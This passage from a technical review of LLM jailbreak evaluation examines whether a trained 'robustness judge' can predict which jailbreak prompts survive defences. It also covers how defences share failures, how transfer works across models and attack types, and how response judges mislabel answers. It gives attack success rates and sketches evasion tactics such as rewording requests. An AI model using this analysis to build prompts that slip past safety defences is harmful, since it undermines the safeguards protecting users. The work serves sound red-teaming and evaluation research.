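In the detective novel example, a tester could reword "Who did it?" as a question about how detectives usually identify a murderer. That prompt would get past almost any defence on any model, because the answer doesn't reveal who the murderer is. A robustness judge trained on a response judge's mistakes could learn to approve such prompts, and its scores would appear to transfer very well. One of the printed successes has this problem. The original request was for instructions on fooling a measuring device, but the visible part of the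 answer mostly lists ordinary reasons why such a device can be wrong.

Li and colleagues explain the transfer differently. They suggest that a prompt which beats one defence activates neurons tied to strong malicious features, and that these features are hard for other defences to suppress. They cite the improvement on the twelve pairs as support, but they didn't look inside the models, and prompts that ask for less would produce the same improvement. Human ratings of how fully each answer serves the original request would help distinguish the two explanations.

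The choice of response judge also makes a large difference to the measured ASR. The default judge classifies an answer as a jailbreak or a refusal. Li and colleagues also scored their main results with GPT-4, giving it the original request and counting an answer as a success only if it scored 10 out of 10. For the full attack on Llama 2 behind SmoothLLM, the ASR was 33.7% with the default judge and 10.2% with GPT-4.

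The stricter scoring by GPT-4 also shrinks the attack's lead over its rivals. On Vicuna, averaged over six defences, the attack scored 11 points higher than the best alternative under the default judge, but only 0.3 points higher under GPT-4 (41.7% against 41.4%). Li and colleagues give no GPT-4 scores for the attack with and without the robustness judge, so it isn't known how much of the 20-point improvement would remain.

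Finally, extra tries can raise an attack's success rate and make its prompts seem better than they are. The full attack had up to 50 tries per request on Vicuna and Guanaco, and up to 200 on Llama 2. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that repetition alone can make plain requests to this Llama 2 model succeed. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. The success rate of 50 unchanged requests rose from 0% with one try each to 50% with 100 tries each (about 42% by informal manual inspection).

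Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing how many answers each could collect and how many separate searches one of them ran. If the search with the judge tried a different number of prompts per request than the search without it, that difference could explain some of the improvement.

### How to validate a robustness judge

A proper validation would have the judge score prompts first, then test all of them, including borderline prompts and those the judge rejects. It would also need prompts that differ from the training data in each of the ways that matter, first one at a time and then together. The existing test covers some of these differences better than others.

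| Held out from training | Test by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Requests | At most 51 of the 196 were new |
| Attack types | None, since the same search produced the training and test prompts |
| Target models | Two, both fine-tuned from Llama models |
| Defences | Three, two of which add a fixed text |

The largest gap in the judge's training data is its coverage of attack types. Li and colleagues describe their judge as suitable for "any" jailbreak prompt, which should include role-play scenarios, optimised strings and prompts in other languages, but they trained it only on rewordings. Suitable collections exist, such as the one in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), which applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 requests and collected ten answers to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts from every model it covered. At a correlation of 0.3 within requests,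 that set has an effective size of about 970, nearly twice that of the judge's training set, with a quarter as many prompts. A tester could train a judge on 32 strategies, test it on the one left out, and repeat for each strategy.

Near-duplicate defences make a held-out test too easy. RPO, for example, isn't very new to a judge trained on DPP, so it would be better to hold out whole kinds of defence at once. Each defence should also be set up properly for the model it protects, or the test may only show that the judge can predict success against a weakened version. Li and colleagues, for example, used DPP and RPO texts made for other models when they tested Vicuna and Guanaco.

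#### Comparing with simpler predictors

The judge should have to beat a predictor that is given only the original request, not the reworded prompt. Some requests are so mild that almost any wording works. Suppose that 80% of prompts succeed for half of the requests, and only 10% for the other half. A predictor that knows which half a request belongs to would reach an AUROC of 0.85, although it couldn't tell a good jailbreak prompt from a bad one for the same request.

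This would affect almost any test that pools prompts from different requests, but not the comparison by Li and colleagues, where the judge had to choose between rewordings of the same request. A tester can avoid the problem by also calculating the AUROC separately for each request, where the request-only predictor would get exactly 0.5.

The requests also need testing without a jailbreak. On Guanaco, 26% of these plain requests succeeded behind the paraphrasing defence. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore pairs every ASR with a baseline rate, the share of answers that break the rules when the requests are plain. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing the plain requests with the same settings and number of tries as the attack.

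#### Calibration for each defence

A tester should check calibration separately for each combination of model and defence, in groups of prompts with similar scores. Given the range from 6% to 82% in the existing results, the raw scores will be wrong for some combinations. The judge can still be useful if it still ranks prompts correctly, because a tester could run a few hundred prompts against a new defence and fit a curve that converts scores into success rates for that defence.

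Such a correction, however, requires access to the defence, and it must be derived from different requests than those used to check it. It also means the judge no longer makes predictions about untested defences, which was part of its original purpose.

#### Sample size and cost

Confidence intervals should account for prompts being grouped by request. The simplest way is to resample whole requests instead of single prompts and recalculate the result each time. Treating 42,730 prompts from 150 requests as independent would give a 95% interval of plus or minus half a percentage point around a success rate of 50%. With an effective sample size of 500, the interval is plus or minus 4.4 points.

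For an interval of plus or minus 5 points, a tester needs an effective sample size of about 384. At a correlation of 0.3, 142 requests with ten prompts each would be enough, or 1,420 prompts in total. With 285 prompts per request, as in the training set, the tester would still need 116 requests, and more than 33,000 prompts.

Running 1,420 prompts ten times each on all twelve pairs would take about 554,000 answers. The three pairs with SmoothLLM account for 426,000 of these, because each try needs ten copies of the prompt. The total is a little over half the number of answers Li and colleagues used for their training labels. People would also have to check a sample of the answers, because an error shared by the training labels and the test would otherwise go unnoticed.

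Building and testing a judge takes much more work for models that are hard to jailbreak. The three target models date from 2023, and the *AI Security Leaderboard* found no universal jailbreak for the strongest models of 2026. If 1% of prompts succeed against such a model, a test with 1,420 prompts will contain about 14 successful ones, too few to measure recall with any precision. A judge that multiplies the odds of success by 2.4 would also be much less helpful, because it would raise the success rate of the prompts it approves only from 1% to 2.3%. An attacker would still have to test about 43 approved prompts for each one that works.

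## Whether surviving one defence predicts surviving another

Li and colleagues trained their robustness judge on one defence and one model, yet it improved their attack in all twelve combinations of model and defence that they tried. For such a judge to work in general, three things have to be true:

1. Defences tend to fail on the same prompts.
2. Whatever those prompts have in common shows in their text.
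3. It stays the same across target models and types of attack.

Other researchers have tested parts of this argument, mostly in studies that were not about robustness judges. Defences often fail against the same attacks, but much of this overlap exists because some requests are easier to get a model to answer than others. Predictions carry over fairly well between similar models but badly to new types of attack.

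### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose one defence fails on a share $p_1$ of prompts and another fails on a share $p_2$. Count each failure as 1 and each success of the defence as 0, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two. Then

$$\Pr[\text{both fail}] = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

This formula is exact because it rearranges the definition of correlation. With $p_1 = 0.4$, $p_2 = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.5$, both defences fail on 23% of prompts, compared with 12% if their failures were independent. A prompt that survives the first defence has a 58% chance of surviving the second, compared with 30% for prompts in general and 11% for prompts that the first defence stops.

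A judge that predicted the first defence perfectly would therefore be useful for the second, though far from perfect. It would find 77% of the prompts that beat the second defence, with a false positive rate of 24%.

The correlation often can't reach 1. In this example the two defences can't both fail on more than 30% of prompts, so $\rho$ is at most 0.80. For the same reason, the chance of beating the second defence after beating the first is at most $p_2/p_1$. If the second defence is much stronger than the first, that limit is very low.

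Survival can also be correlated between defences that have nothing in common, if both fail more often on the same requests. Suppose that each of two defences fails on 80% of prompts for half of the requests and on 10% for the other half, and that their failures are independent for any given request. Over all prompts, the correlation is 0.49, and surviving one defence raises a prompt's chance of surviving the other from 45% to 72%. But for someone choosing between rewordings of a single request, results against the first defence would not help predict which rewordings survive the second.

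### Seven defences and the same requests

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured these correlations for seven defences on Vicuna and Llama 2. They wanted to know whether stacking defences helps. Stacking works best when the defences fail on different prompts, whereas a robustness judge needs them to fail on the same ones.

The seven defences were a likelihood filter, a statistic that flags odd-looking tokens, a guard model, a system prompt that encourages refusals, a perturbation defence with four copies, and two probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, in this case to detect harmful prompts.

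Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that are easy to mix up:

- whether two defences fail on the same request, when the attacker writes a different prompt for each defence
- whether they fail on the same prompt
- how often an attack gets past all the defences running together

A robustness judge scores a single prompt, so the relevant measure is how often the same prompt gets past both defences. How often the same request gets past both can't replace it, because an attacker might be able to get every request past either defence, but only with prompts that the other would stop.

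To measure the same-request quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated search against each defence separately, for 100 requests, and repeated everything three times. On Vicuna, the 15 pairs of defences that didn't include the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65, but none of these pairs could be distinguished from two separate runs of the same search with no defence, which had an average correlation of 0.62. Only five pairs exceeded that average, by at most 0.03, while the three estimates behind it spanned 0.09.

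Request difficulty accounts for most of the correlation. When Alotaibi and Ahmed held constant how often each request succeeded with no defence, the average correlation for the 15 pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. They also fitted a statistical model in which difficulty was the only thing the defences shared, and it reproduced 83% of the observed correlation.

The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations of 0.11 or less. The guard let through only 3% of attempts, so it had almost no failures to correlate with those of the other defences.

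Of the six defences other than the guard, five left the ASR within the margin of error of the undefended 74%. Comparing two defences that have no effect is the same as comparing two undefended runs, so the correlation should be near 0.62. Only the perturbation defence clearly helped, lowering the ASR to 65%, and its pairings with the other five had the five lowest correlations. Even those low correlations may be noise, since agreement between separate runs against the perturbation defence was only 0.42.

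The drop of 71% matters more for a robustness judge. A judge trained on prompts from many requests can do well by learning which requests are easy, and its predictions will then seem to transfer between defences.

### The same prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran all 800 final prompts from the eight searches (one per defence and one with no defence) against every defence on Vicuna, and against the undefended model. The undefended runs make it possible to see how much each defence changed the results.

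| Defence | Prompts blocked | ASR | Correlation with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.5% | – |
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 73.5% | 1.00 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 73.5% | 1.00 |
| Token statistic | 7 | 72.8% | 0.98 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 71.1% | 0.94 |
| Refusal system prompt | 0 | 71.3% | 0.65 |
| Perturbation defence | 0 | 57.0% | 0.44 |
| Guard model | 786 | 1.4% | 0.07 |

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe have a correlation of 1.00 with each other because neither blocked a single prompt, so both passed on whatever Vicuna answered. For 18 of the 21 pairs of defences, Alotaibi and Ahmed could predict the correlation to within 0.04 by taking the smaller of the two defences' correlations with the no-defence condition. The other three pairs are those among the guard model, the system prompt and the perturbation defence, and their correlations were 0.015 to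 0.055 lower than predicted.

The system prompt and the perturbation defence are the most useful pair to compare, because both changed many outcomes and both still failed often. Their correlation is about 0.4. By the formula above, a prompt that beat the system prompt had roughly a 70% chance of beating the perturbation defence, compared with 57% for all 800 prompts. Surviving the system prompt therefore predicted surviving the perturbation defence, but no better than success on undefended Vicuna did, which also gave a 70% chance.

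The training labels of Li and colleagues mix how strong a prompt is with how well it withstands perturbation. If the Vicuna result is typical, strength alone may explain much of the transfer between defences, and labels from undefended models, which are easier to collect, might work almost as well.

The guard model's correlation of 0.07 is the highest possible given success rates of 73.5% without the guard and 1.4% with it, so it isn't evidence that the guard fails on different prompts from the rest. Practically every prompt that beat the guard also worked without it. But success against the perturbation defence is useless for predicting success against the guard. At most 2.5% of the prompts that beat the perturbation defence also beat the guard, so a judge that had learned to predict only the perturbation defence would be wrong about the guard at least 39 times out of 40 when it predicted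 success.

These same-prompt figures come from one run of each search, so it is unknown how much they would vary between runs. They also pool all 100 requests, so they partly reflect differences in request difficulty. Alotaibi and Ahmed don't report correlations within requests, which would come closest to what a robustness judge needs. Readers could calculate them from the published results, because the 800 prompts include eight for each request.

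On Llama 2, the search succeeded on only about 15% of requests, too few for a stable same-request comparison. Request difficulty accounted for 34% of the correlation there, about half as much as on Vicuna.

The same-prompt results on Llama 2 are more informative. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but outcomes with the probe still had a correlation of 0.97 with outcomes on the undefended model, because almost everything it blocked would have failed anyway. The token statistic blocked only 295 prompts, but many of them would have worked, and the correlation was 0.52. For six pairs in which both defences changed the outcome, the rule that worked on Vicuna was off by 0.155 on average. Defences that change outcomes can therefore differ in ways that a test on the undefended model doesn't reveal.

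### Several defences at once

Many systems run several defences together, so Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their search against whole stacks, adjusting it to each stack (an adaptive attack). With all six defences other than the guard model stacked on Vicuna, the attack succeeded on 57% of requests. When they attacked the six separately, only 47% of requests succeeded against all six. They conclude that testing defences one at a time makes a stack look safer than it is.

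Chance could explain much of this gap, though. A request counts towards the 47% only if it succeeds in six separate runs, and any of those runs could fail by bad luck. Even with no defences, by the formula above, two runs would both succeed on only about 67% of requests, although each succeeds on 74%. The results were similar for three pairs of defences that did little or nothing on their own. With these pairs, 65% to 67% of requests succeeded in both separate runs, and 72% to 76% succeeded when the two defences ran together.

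Ordinary requests give better evidence that defences interact, because they involve no search. The full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that no single defence refused. One defence can change the text or activations that another takes as input. A prompt's chance of surviving a stack therefore isn't a simple function of its chances of surviving each defence, and a judge would need training labels from the stack itself.

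### Reading success from the prompt

The text of a prompt shows whether it is a jailbreak and of what type. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), classifiers based on BERT, a small language model, were the best at separating known jailbreak prompts from other prompts. They also sorted jailbreaks into types with more than 80% accuracy. But detecting a jailbreak is a different task from predicting whether it will succeed, because a famous prompt may be very easy to recognise even if it no longer works on anything.

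Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed. The probes used the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The attempts applied 35 types of attack to 300 requests, on five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with no added defences. They report 10,800 attempts in total, although 35 times 300 is 10,500.

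On attack types seen in training, the probes were above 80% accurate for two Llama models and a Mistral model, and at least 70% accurate for Qwen and Gemma. Guessing would have been 50% accurate, because Kirch and colleagues balanced the data so that half of the attempts succeeded.

In practice, successes are much rarer. On Llama 3.1, the median attack type worked on 4% of requests. At that rate, a probe that classified 80% of successes and 80% of failures correctly would have a precision of 14%.

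The probes could also have done well by recognising the attack type and learning how often it worked. Kirch and colleagues describe a random split, which puts the same attack types, and probably the same requests, in both the training and the test data. Success rates also differed a lot between attack types (on Mistral the median was 26% and the best above 90%).

A robustness judge that reads only the prompt's text has less information than these probes, which use activations that reflect how the target model processed the prompt. The judge has to predict that processing without running the model. But the probes were tiny. One had a single hidden layer of eight units, whereas Li and colleagues fine-tuned all 7 billion parameters of a language model on four times as many examples. A large judge could pick up patterns that a small probe misses.

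### New types of attack

Kirch and colleagues removed the shortcut by leaving out one attack type at a time. For each of the ten most successful types, they trained a probe on the rest and tested it on the missing one. The average accuracy was typically below 70%, and only a few probes got above 80%. Many did worse than chance, so what they had learned from the other attacks was misleading for the new one.

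The Mistral model was an exception, with consistently higher accuracy on new attack types. Kirch and colleagues say it had no safety fine-tuning. Different attacks may get around safety training in different ways. If so, a model with little safety training would be easier to predict.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks rely on different features of the prompt, though they add that universal features might still exist in a form their probes couldn't detect. Even so, their finding is a problem for a judge that learned from a single type of attack, as the one by Li and colleagues did. What it learned about rewordings might not help it judge role-play prompts, and might even make its predictions worse.

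Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar problem with the defences. They repeated their Vicuna measurements with a second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts. This attack had about a thirtieth of the first one's budget and did much worse against most defences.

| Defence on Vicuna | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Refusal system prompt | 75% | 7% |
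| Perturbation defence | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The guard model was the strongest defence against the first attack but barely improved on having no defence against the second. The small budget can't explain this, because the second attack had fewer tries and still got past the guard more often. A judge trained on prompts from the first attack would have wrongly predicted that almost none of the second attack's prompts would get past the guard.

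Request difficulty also changed with the attack. Under any given defence, the correlation between two attacks' successes across requests was at most 0.21. This is partly because the attacks had very different success rates, which limits how high the correlation can go. But a judge that has learned which requests are easy for one attack can't assume the same requests will be easy for another.

### New target models

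The evidence for transfer between models is better. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* covers every pairing of 20 open models. For each pair, the researchers used a prompt's average score over ten answers on one model to predict whether the best of ten answers on the other would count as a success.

They also measured how similarly two models represent ordinary text. For each of 10,000 harmless instructions, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model and checked how much the two lists overlapped. Prompts that were strong on one model always transferred well to very similar models. Transfer between dissimilar models varied, but was still strong for some pairs.

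To test whether similarity causes transfer, the researchers trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions. In one of the three pairs they tried, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, prompts that were strong on the imitating model then worked better on the model it imitated. This supports the idea that jailbreaks exploit something in the models' shared representations, but doesn't quite prove it, because imitation may also change other things, such as how readily a model follows odd instructions.

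A model can also remain vulnerable to the same jailbreak prompts after fine-tuning. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that a base model's activations contain information about which prompts will also work on its fine-tuned versions.

These results are compatible with those of Kirch and colleagues. One type of prompt may work on two similar models for the same reason, while another type works on both for a different reason. Transfer would then be good between models but poor between attack types. This explanation also fits the results of Li and colleagues, who applied their judge to only one type of attack, on models that all derive from Llama.

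The study of 20 models used a direct test on another model as its predictor, whereas a robustness judge would read the prompt's text. None of the models had added defences, which may behave differently from one model to the next. In the same-prompt tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, the perturbation defence lowered the ASR of one set of prompts on Vicuna from 76% to 54%, but the ASR of the equivalent set on Llama 2 rose from 15% to 17%. Yet in the tests by Li and colleagues, a perturbation defence on Llama 2 lowered the ASR of their unfiltered search from 90% to 16%. Whether a prompt survives perturbation seems to depend on the combination of model and prompt type.

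Results for commercial models are uneven as well. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, the attack that did best against GPT-5.1, with an ASR of 94%, succeeded every time on Qwen3-14B and never on GPT-OSS-120B. Whole classes of attack changed places between models:

| Class of attack | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Draws many candidate prompts and keeps the best | 51% | 45% |
| Revises prompts using the target model's answers | 27% | 72% |

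A judge with one fixed score per prompt can't reproduce both orders. But 20 of the 30 attacks had an ASR of at least 50% on six or more of the ten models, so a judge that recognised the generally strong attacks would beat guessing. Many of the attacks generate new prompts for each model, so fixed prompts might be ranked more or less consistently than the attacks were.

### The same model with different instructions

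Even on one model, a jailbreak prompt doesn't have a fixed success rate. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested seven open models with three attacks on 50 requests. They produced every jailbreak prompt against a model with no special instructions, then sent the same prompts to that model under five system prompts, each describing a personality such as agreeable or conscientious.

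On the smaller Llama 2 model, one attack's success rate rose from 2% to 58% under the conscientious personality. On Llama 3.1, another attack's success rate fell from 54% to 2% under one of the five personalities. Requests without a jailbreak never succeeded under any of the personality instructions, so the instructions didn't simply disable the safety training.

In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality gave a higher ASR than the default. Noise could account for some of these increases, because the highest of five noisy results will often exceed a single one, and each request is worth 2 percentage points. However, a change from 2% to 58% is 28 requests out of 50, far more than noise would produce.

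Everyday instructions had similar effects. Park and colleagues tried 15 role descriptions from a public collection on the larger Llama 2 model. The attack's ASR fell from its default of 14% to 4% when the model played a performance engineer, and rose to 64% when the model played a philosophy tutor.

No simple rule predicts which instructions are risky. On the smaller Llama 2 model, the conscientious personality raised the ASR of one attack by 56 points, raised another's by 4 points and left the third's unchanged. Wording also matters. On the larger model, the agreeable personality gave an ASR of 6% in its original wording and 18% on average over ten paraphrases.

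A robustness judge isn't given the system prompt, so it gives a jailbreak prompt the same score whether the target is told to act as an engineer or a tutor. A probe can do better because the target's activations also reflect the system prompt. When Park and colleagues trained a probe on the personalities, it predicted success with an AUROC of about 0.97, and it still reached 0.89 on the role descriptions, which weren't in its training data. The same 50 requests were used throughout, so some of that accuracy may again come from learning which requests are easy.

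The obvious remedy is to give the robustness judge the system prompt along with the jailbreak prompt. Its score would then apply only to that set-up, and the judge's user would have to know the system prompt. A developer testing its own product knows it, but an outsider testing a commercial chatbot usually doesn't.

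## Errors in the labels: how response judges misread success

A robustness judge learns from a response judge's labels of which attacks succeeded, and some of those labels are wrong. Random mistakes only add noise, but mistakes that depend on how an answer is written are more harmful, because a robustness judge can learn to predict the style of an answer instead of its content.

### From the true rate to the reported one

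Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. A response judge reports a success either when it recognises a real one, which it does at its true positive rate (TPR), or when it mistakes a failure for one, which it does at its false positive rate (FPR). On average, the reported rate is therefore

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%. The response judge is 80% accurate on both, but it estimates the success rate at 46% for the first and 60% for the second. Its TPR and FPR are therefore 76% and 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second.

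Unequal errors can also reverse a ranking, as Nguyen and colleagues point out for pairs of attacks. If the first system's true rate were 60%, the judge would report 52%, and that system would look safer than the second despite being more vulnerable.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite real cases of unequal errors. Two response judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's unusual style of safe answer as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Another response judge flagged answers that contained only control symbols.

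### What the robustness judge learns

The same formula applies to a single prompt with survival probability $s$. The chance that the response judge records a success is

$$\mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,s,$$

and a robustness judge trained on enough labels will approximate this number instead of $s$. With a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 16%, it would give 0.16 to a prompt that never works and 0.97 to one that always does. Its scores would be badly calibrated at the low end, but they would still rank the prompts correctly.

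The ranking is reliable only if the error rates are the same for every prompt, and a defence can make them differ. Suppose the detective novel's publisher adds a defence that makes the chatbot begin with "I'm sorry, I can't give away the ending", but the chatbot then names the gardener anyway. The attack has succeeded, but the answer now looks like a refusal.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, put one sentence of refusal in front of harmful answers that three small chat models, prompted to act as response judges, had correctly flagged. The judges changed their verdicts on 39% to 88% of the answers, although the harmful text was still there. The refusal sentence also misled a human annotator twice in a check of 80 verdicts changed by this and similar additions.

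The least affected of the three, Phi-3.5-mini, normally had a TPR of 65% and an FPR of 13%. If half of a prompt's answers are truly harmful, the measured success rate is 39%. If each harmful answer starts with a refusal, the measured rate falls to about 26%. A defence that only added these refusals would appear to stop a third of the successes, even though the answers were still harmful. A robustness judge trained on these labels would also rank a prompt that triggers the opening refusal below an equally effective prompt that doesn't.

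Each training label of Li and colleagues summarises 20 answers, which gives some protection against random errors by the response judge but not against systematic ones. Suppose a prompt never truly works and the judge wrongly flags 16% of its answers, independently of each other. The prompt would average about 3 apparent successes, and would almost never reach the 14 needed for the label "robust". But answers to near-identical prompts resemble each other, so the judge tends to make the same mistake on many of them. If it misreads 80% of one prompt's answers as successes, that prompt has a 91% chance of being labelled "robust".

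### Two audits that seem to disagree

Gao compared response judges' verdicts with human labels on 596 answers from the validation set of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that comes with its own fine-tuned classifier. Three people had labelled each answer, and he treated the majority label as correct. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his figures.

| Response judge | Precision | Recall (TPR) | FPR | Reported ASR |
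|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 1% | 3% |

The same answers have an ASR of 53% or 3%, depending on the judge. This gap is wider than the one Li and colleagues found when they switched response judges and their attack's ASR dropped from 33.7% to 10.2%. Gao didn't tune the prompts for the three chat models, so his wording may explain part of their low recall.

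Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, reached a much gloomier result. They ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests, and had StrongREJECT, a response judge that scores answers from 0 to 1, pick out those above 0.5. People then rated 6,642 of the flagged answers on a five-point scale, on which partial compliance already counted as harmful. They found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. StrongREJECT was therefore right about only 22% of the answers it had flagged. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.)

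Next, Schwinn and colleagues gave four other response judges 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On answers to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 and 58% for the larger of two Gemma models. A different cut-off wouldn't have helped much. On Llama's answers, the AUROC of another judge, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

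Using several judges didn't help either. For some requests the four judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Each judge was right only 34% to 45% of the time on answers that just one of the other three had judged correctly. If their errors were independent, a judge's accuracy would not depend on whether the others were wrong. A robustness judge trained only on labels that several response judges agree on could therefore still learn the mistakes they share.

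#### Hard answers and easy ones

The two audits found different accuracies for the same HarmBench classifier, 90% in one and about 50% in the other. Most of the difference probably comes from which answers people labelled. Schwinn and colleagues removed the easy cases by labelling only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, because almost all the others were refusals and labelling them would have used up the budget. For example, a hypothetical judge that gets 900 plain refusals right and guesses on 100 ambiguous answers is 95% accurate overall and 50% accurate on the ambiguous ones.

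Two other studies cover the range in between. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested the classifier on 400 answers that included refusals. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 330 answers from GPT-4o mini after removing those with refusal phrases.

| Answers in the test | Accuracy of the HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|
| 596, refusals included | 90% |
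| 400, refusals included | 88% |
| 330, refusals removed | 80% |
| Only answers flagged by StrongREJECT, balanced | 45% and 58% in the two cases above |

The classifier performs worse when refusals, which are easy to judge, are excluded. On the remaining 330 answers, its precision was 53%, so nearly half of the successes it reported were false.

Selection may not explain everything. The 596 answers come from a set built to validate this classifier, so they probably overstate its accuracy. The studies also define success differently, so some apparent errors are disagreements about the criterion. Huang and colleagues require a complete answer to the original question, while Schwinn and colleagues accept a partial one.

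The more pessimistic audit is more relevant to a robustness judge. Every training prompt in Li and colleagues' set was there because a response judge had flagged an answer to it. Their response judge was different from the one in the audit, so the 22% figure doesn't carry over, but a search that keeps whatever a judge flags will collect that judge's false positives along with the real successes.

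#### Does optimisation make answers more harmful?

Schwinn and colleagues also tracked several attacks during optimisation. The share of answers that people rated harmful stayed roughly flat from early to late in the process. They conclude that optimisation may exploit the judges' weaknesses without making the answers more harmful.

The way the answers were selected limits this conclusion. If an attack raised the share of flagged answers from 1% to 50%, and people always rated 22% of the flagged answers harmful, true successes would rise from 0.2% to 11% of all answers while the curve in the audit stayed flat. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their filter probably favoured non-refusals, which would explain why harm was already high at the start and didn't increase. Their data fit an attack that increasingly overcomes refusals as well as they fit one that only fools the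 judge.

### Less pessimistic comparisons

Mu compared six response judges on two sets of human-labelled answers, the 400 mentioned above and the 330 that Huang and colleagues had collected. Five of the judges need a general language model, and he used the same one for all five. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.

| | 400 answers: accuracy | FPR | 330 answers: accuracy | FPR |
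|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92.3% | 5.8% | 95.2% | 3.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 89.5% | higher | 93.0% | higher |

The HarmBench classifier came third. Judges that give a single overall verdict did worse. The JailbreakBench judge, for example, was 85.5% accurate on the 330 answers, but its precision was only 65%.

StrongREJECT's 93% accuracy on these 330 answers is hard to reconcile with the result of Huang and colleagues, who tested its rubric on the same set and found 81% accuracy and 26% recall. The main known difference is the language model that applied the rubric, which was GPT-4o mini in Huang's test and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in Mu's. Schwinn and colleagues used a third version, a small model fine-tuned to imitate the scores. Readers therefore can't tell a response judge's error rates from its name alone.

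The *AI Security Leaderboard* combined three evaluators, which together agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 answers and gave few false positives. By contrast, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found in a human audit that WildGuard, a widely used open judge, labelled many refusals as compliance but few compliant answers as refusals.

A response judge can make substantial errors without changing a study's conclusions. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) compares four versions of an attack that uses images. A person relabelled 250 answers, with extra weight on borderline ones, and agreed with the judge on 80%. Switching to human labels would have moved the ASR by between −3 and +7 points, depending on the version, without changing any of the paper's main orderings. This is the right check for a comparison because it shows whether the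 judge's errors differ between the things compared.

### Correcting the reported rate

Gao proposes multiplying the attack success rate (ASR) by the response judge's precision, as do Schwinn and colleagues. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, an attack that can make up to 10,000 tries per request had the highest ASR before this correction and the lowest after it.

If the precision is measured on the same mix of answers as the ASR, their product is the share of answers that are both flagged and truly harmful, or $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha$. This is lower than the true success rate only by the share of successes that the judge missed. On Gao's 596 answers, it gives 44% for the HarmBench classifier, close to the true 45%.

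But this precision doesn't hold for a system where successes are rarer. If a well-defended model has a true success rate of 5%, the classifier's TPR of 97.4% and FPR of 16% give a reported ASR of 20%. Multiplying that by 0.835 gives 17%, still more than three times the true rate, because the classifier's precision on this model is about 24%.

Solving the error formula for $\alpha$ works better:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

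This formula recovers the 5%. It is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in the error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the formula in reverse, so a tester who wants to certify that the true failure rate is below a limit first converts that limit into a reported rate. With Gao's figures, a limit of 5% becomes a reported ASR of 20%.

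#### When the better correction fails

The estimator needs accurate error rates, especially when successes are rare. Gao's FPR was estimated from about 326 harmless answers, so its 95% interval is roughly ±4 points. Even if the reported ASR of 20% were exact, that uncertainty alone would mean the true rate could be from about 0% to 10%.

The estimator divides by the difference between TPR and FPR, so a small difference magnifies errors in the reported ASR. No correction can therefore give a reliable estimate when the judge barely distinguishes success from failure. For the weakest of Gao's chat models, the difference is 0.05, and a change of 1 point in the reported ASR moves the estimate by about 19 points.

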